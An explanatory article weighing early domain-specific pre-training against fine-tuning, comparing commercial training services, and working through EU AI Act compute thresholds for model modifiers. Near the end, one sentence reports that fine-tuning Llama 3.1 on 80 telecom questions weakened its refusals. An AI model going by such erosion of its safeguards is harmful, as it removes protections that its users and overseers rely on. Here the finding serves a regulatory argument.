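Adapting a finished model is cheap up front, partly because someone else has paid for its pre-training. DatologyAI's *The Finetuner's Fallacy* argues that the cost of running the model afterwards should count too. If pre-training includes specialist text from the start, a smaller model may do the same job and cost less to run.

In the team's experiments with 300 million tokens of specialist text, mixing it in early also reduced the amount of pre-training needed. The table shows how many times fewer tokens the early mixture needed to match the best loss of a model trained on that text only at the end, after 200 billion tokens of general pre-training. The last column shows how much of the gap between ordinary models of 1 and 3 billion parameters the early mixture closed.

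| Specialist text | Saving in pre-training tokens | Share of the size gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic music | 1.75 times fewer | 81% |
| Mathematical proofs | 1.56 times fewer | 133% |
| Chemistry | 1.40 times fewer | 23% |

The benefit was smallest for chemistry, probably because ordinary web text already contains a lot of it. A separate, better-controlled test with English-Japanese translation showed the same pattern. The less Japanese the rest of the pre-training text contained, the more the model gained from training on translations early. Replay during the final training didn't eliminate this advantage.

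By one estimate, a specialised model with 1 billion parameters becomes cheaper overall than an adapted one with 3 billion after about a trillion tokens of use. A clinic with 1,000 conversations a day, at 2,000 tokens each, would take more than 1,300 years to use that many tokens. A national service with 10 million users, at 1,000 tokens per user per day, would take 100 days.

But both models in this comparison were pre-trained on only 200 billion tokens, while the clinic can download one trained on trillions. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 5.9 trillion tokens, the largest number used for Olmo 3, would take about 197,000 chip-hours and cost $540,000 at October's rental price. The clinic would have to pay roughly that much to get the benefit of early mixing without giving up general ability.

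The method also needs a fair amount of specialist text. Mixing in a set of only 3 or 30 million tokens throughout a long pre-training run helped little and sometimes made the final model worse, because the same passages were repeated too often. Adding the text only in the last 20 billion tokens worked better for the 30-million-token set, but the 3-million-token set was too small even for that. The clinic's own leaflets would probably fall into this range.

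DatologyAI sells data curation, so it has a commercial interest in persuading companies to put their own data into pre-training. Its experiments are still useful evidence about when to add such data, and the team says the right choice depends on the amount of data, the field and how heavily people will use the model. The argument for adding it during pre-training is strongest for a government or large company that already plans to pre-train a model.

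### Which methods a customer can buy

Anyone with an open model, enough chips and the right engineers can use every method in the data table. Commercial services remove much of the technical work, but many don't offer training on raw text.

AWS has narrowed access to these methods in one service and expanded it in another. In September 2025, its guide to Bedrock, a service for using and adapting models, was called *Customize a model with fine-tuning or continued pre-training in Amazon Bedrock*. By July 2026, the corresponding page, *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*, listed only fine-tuning, and the only Anthropic model on the list was Claude 3 Haiku, from 2024. The second service, SageMaker AI, offers instruction tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning without asking customers to manage the chips (*Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for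 12 additional models*, 2026).

For raw text, AWS sells Nova Forge, which works with Amazon's Nova models. AWS's *Nova Forge SDK* lists continual pre-training along with the other methods. Customers can start from a version saved before the end of Nova's training, which is still easy to change, and mix Amazon's training data with their own as replay. Developers seldom release such early versions or text suitable for replay. Nova Forge cost $100,000 a year at launch, according to SiliconANGLE's *AWS introduces Nova Forge for training bespoke 'Novella' frontier models* (2025). That is about 300 times the rental cost of the clinic's single run on 3.5 billion tokens.

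The French company Mistral AI offers a similar service. *Mistral Forge* covers training on large collections of internal data, post-training and reinforcement learning, and the company suggests that governments use it for different languages and dialects. eWeek's *Mistral Forge Gives Enterprises a New Way to Build Custom AI Models* also lists continual pre-training among Mistral's services. A health ministry might be able to buy the service on behalf of many clinics.

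OpenAI is ending self-service tuning. Under its published timetable, organisations new to tuning have had no access since May 2026, and remaining customers can't start new training after 6 January 2027. Tuned models stop working when OpenAI retires the models they are based on, which for GPT-4.1 happens on 14 January. A clinic that keeps its own copy of an open model doesn't face that deadline. It also keeps its data in-house, whereas OpenAI's listed price for using a tuned o4-mini is halved for customers who agree to share data.

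### When a modified model makes the clinic a provider

The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models, and anyone who modifies a model substantially enough can become a provider too. In its July guidelines, the European Commission (2025) says the main test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning its potential for large-scale harm.

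The Commission generally presumes such a change if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original model. If the modifier neither knows nor can estimate that figure, the threshold is a third of 10^23 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^22, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*. For models the law classes as posing systemic risk, this fallback threshold is a third of 10^25.

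The clinic's run uses 1.68 × 10^20 operations, about 1/200 of the lower limit. The 70-billion-parameter run in the cost table uses 4.2 × 10^22, so it would exceed that limit if nobody could estimate how much computing was used to train the original model. If that amount were known, the run would probably be far below the threshold. When a developer trains all the weights of the same model, the number of parameters cancels out and the comparison depends only on the number of tokens. If the original model had been trained on 5.9 trillion tokens, another 100 billion would be 1.7% of that.

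*European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) notes that few current modifications are likely to reach the threshold of a third of the original model's training compute. But *General-purpose AI models* (CMS) describes the threshold as a rule of thumb, so staying below it doesn't settle whether the modifier counts as a provider. Compute is also a poor measure of how much a model has changed. Training on just 80 telecom questions weakened Llama 3.1's refusals, with a tiny fraction of the compute needed to reach the threshold.

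A modifier that becomes a provider has duties only for its modification, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), so it would have to document its own training and data, for example, but not the original developer's. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission scheduled enforcement to begin on 2 August 2026, as PYMNTS reported. Staying below the threshold doesn't exempt a clinic from other rules, such as those on medical devices and patient data.
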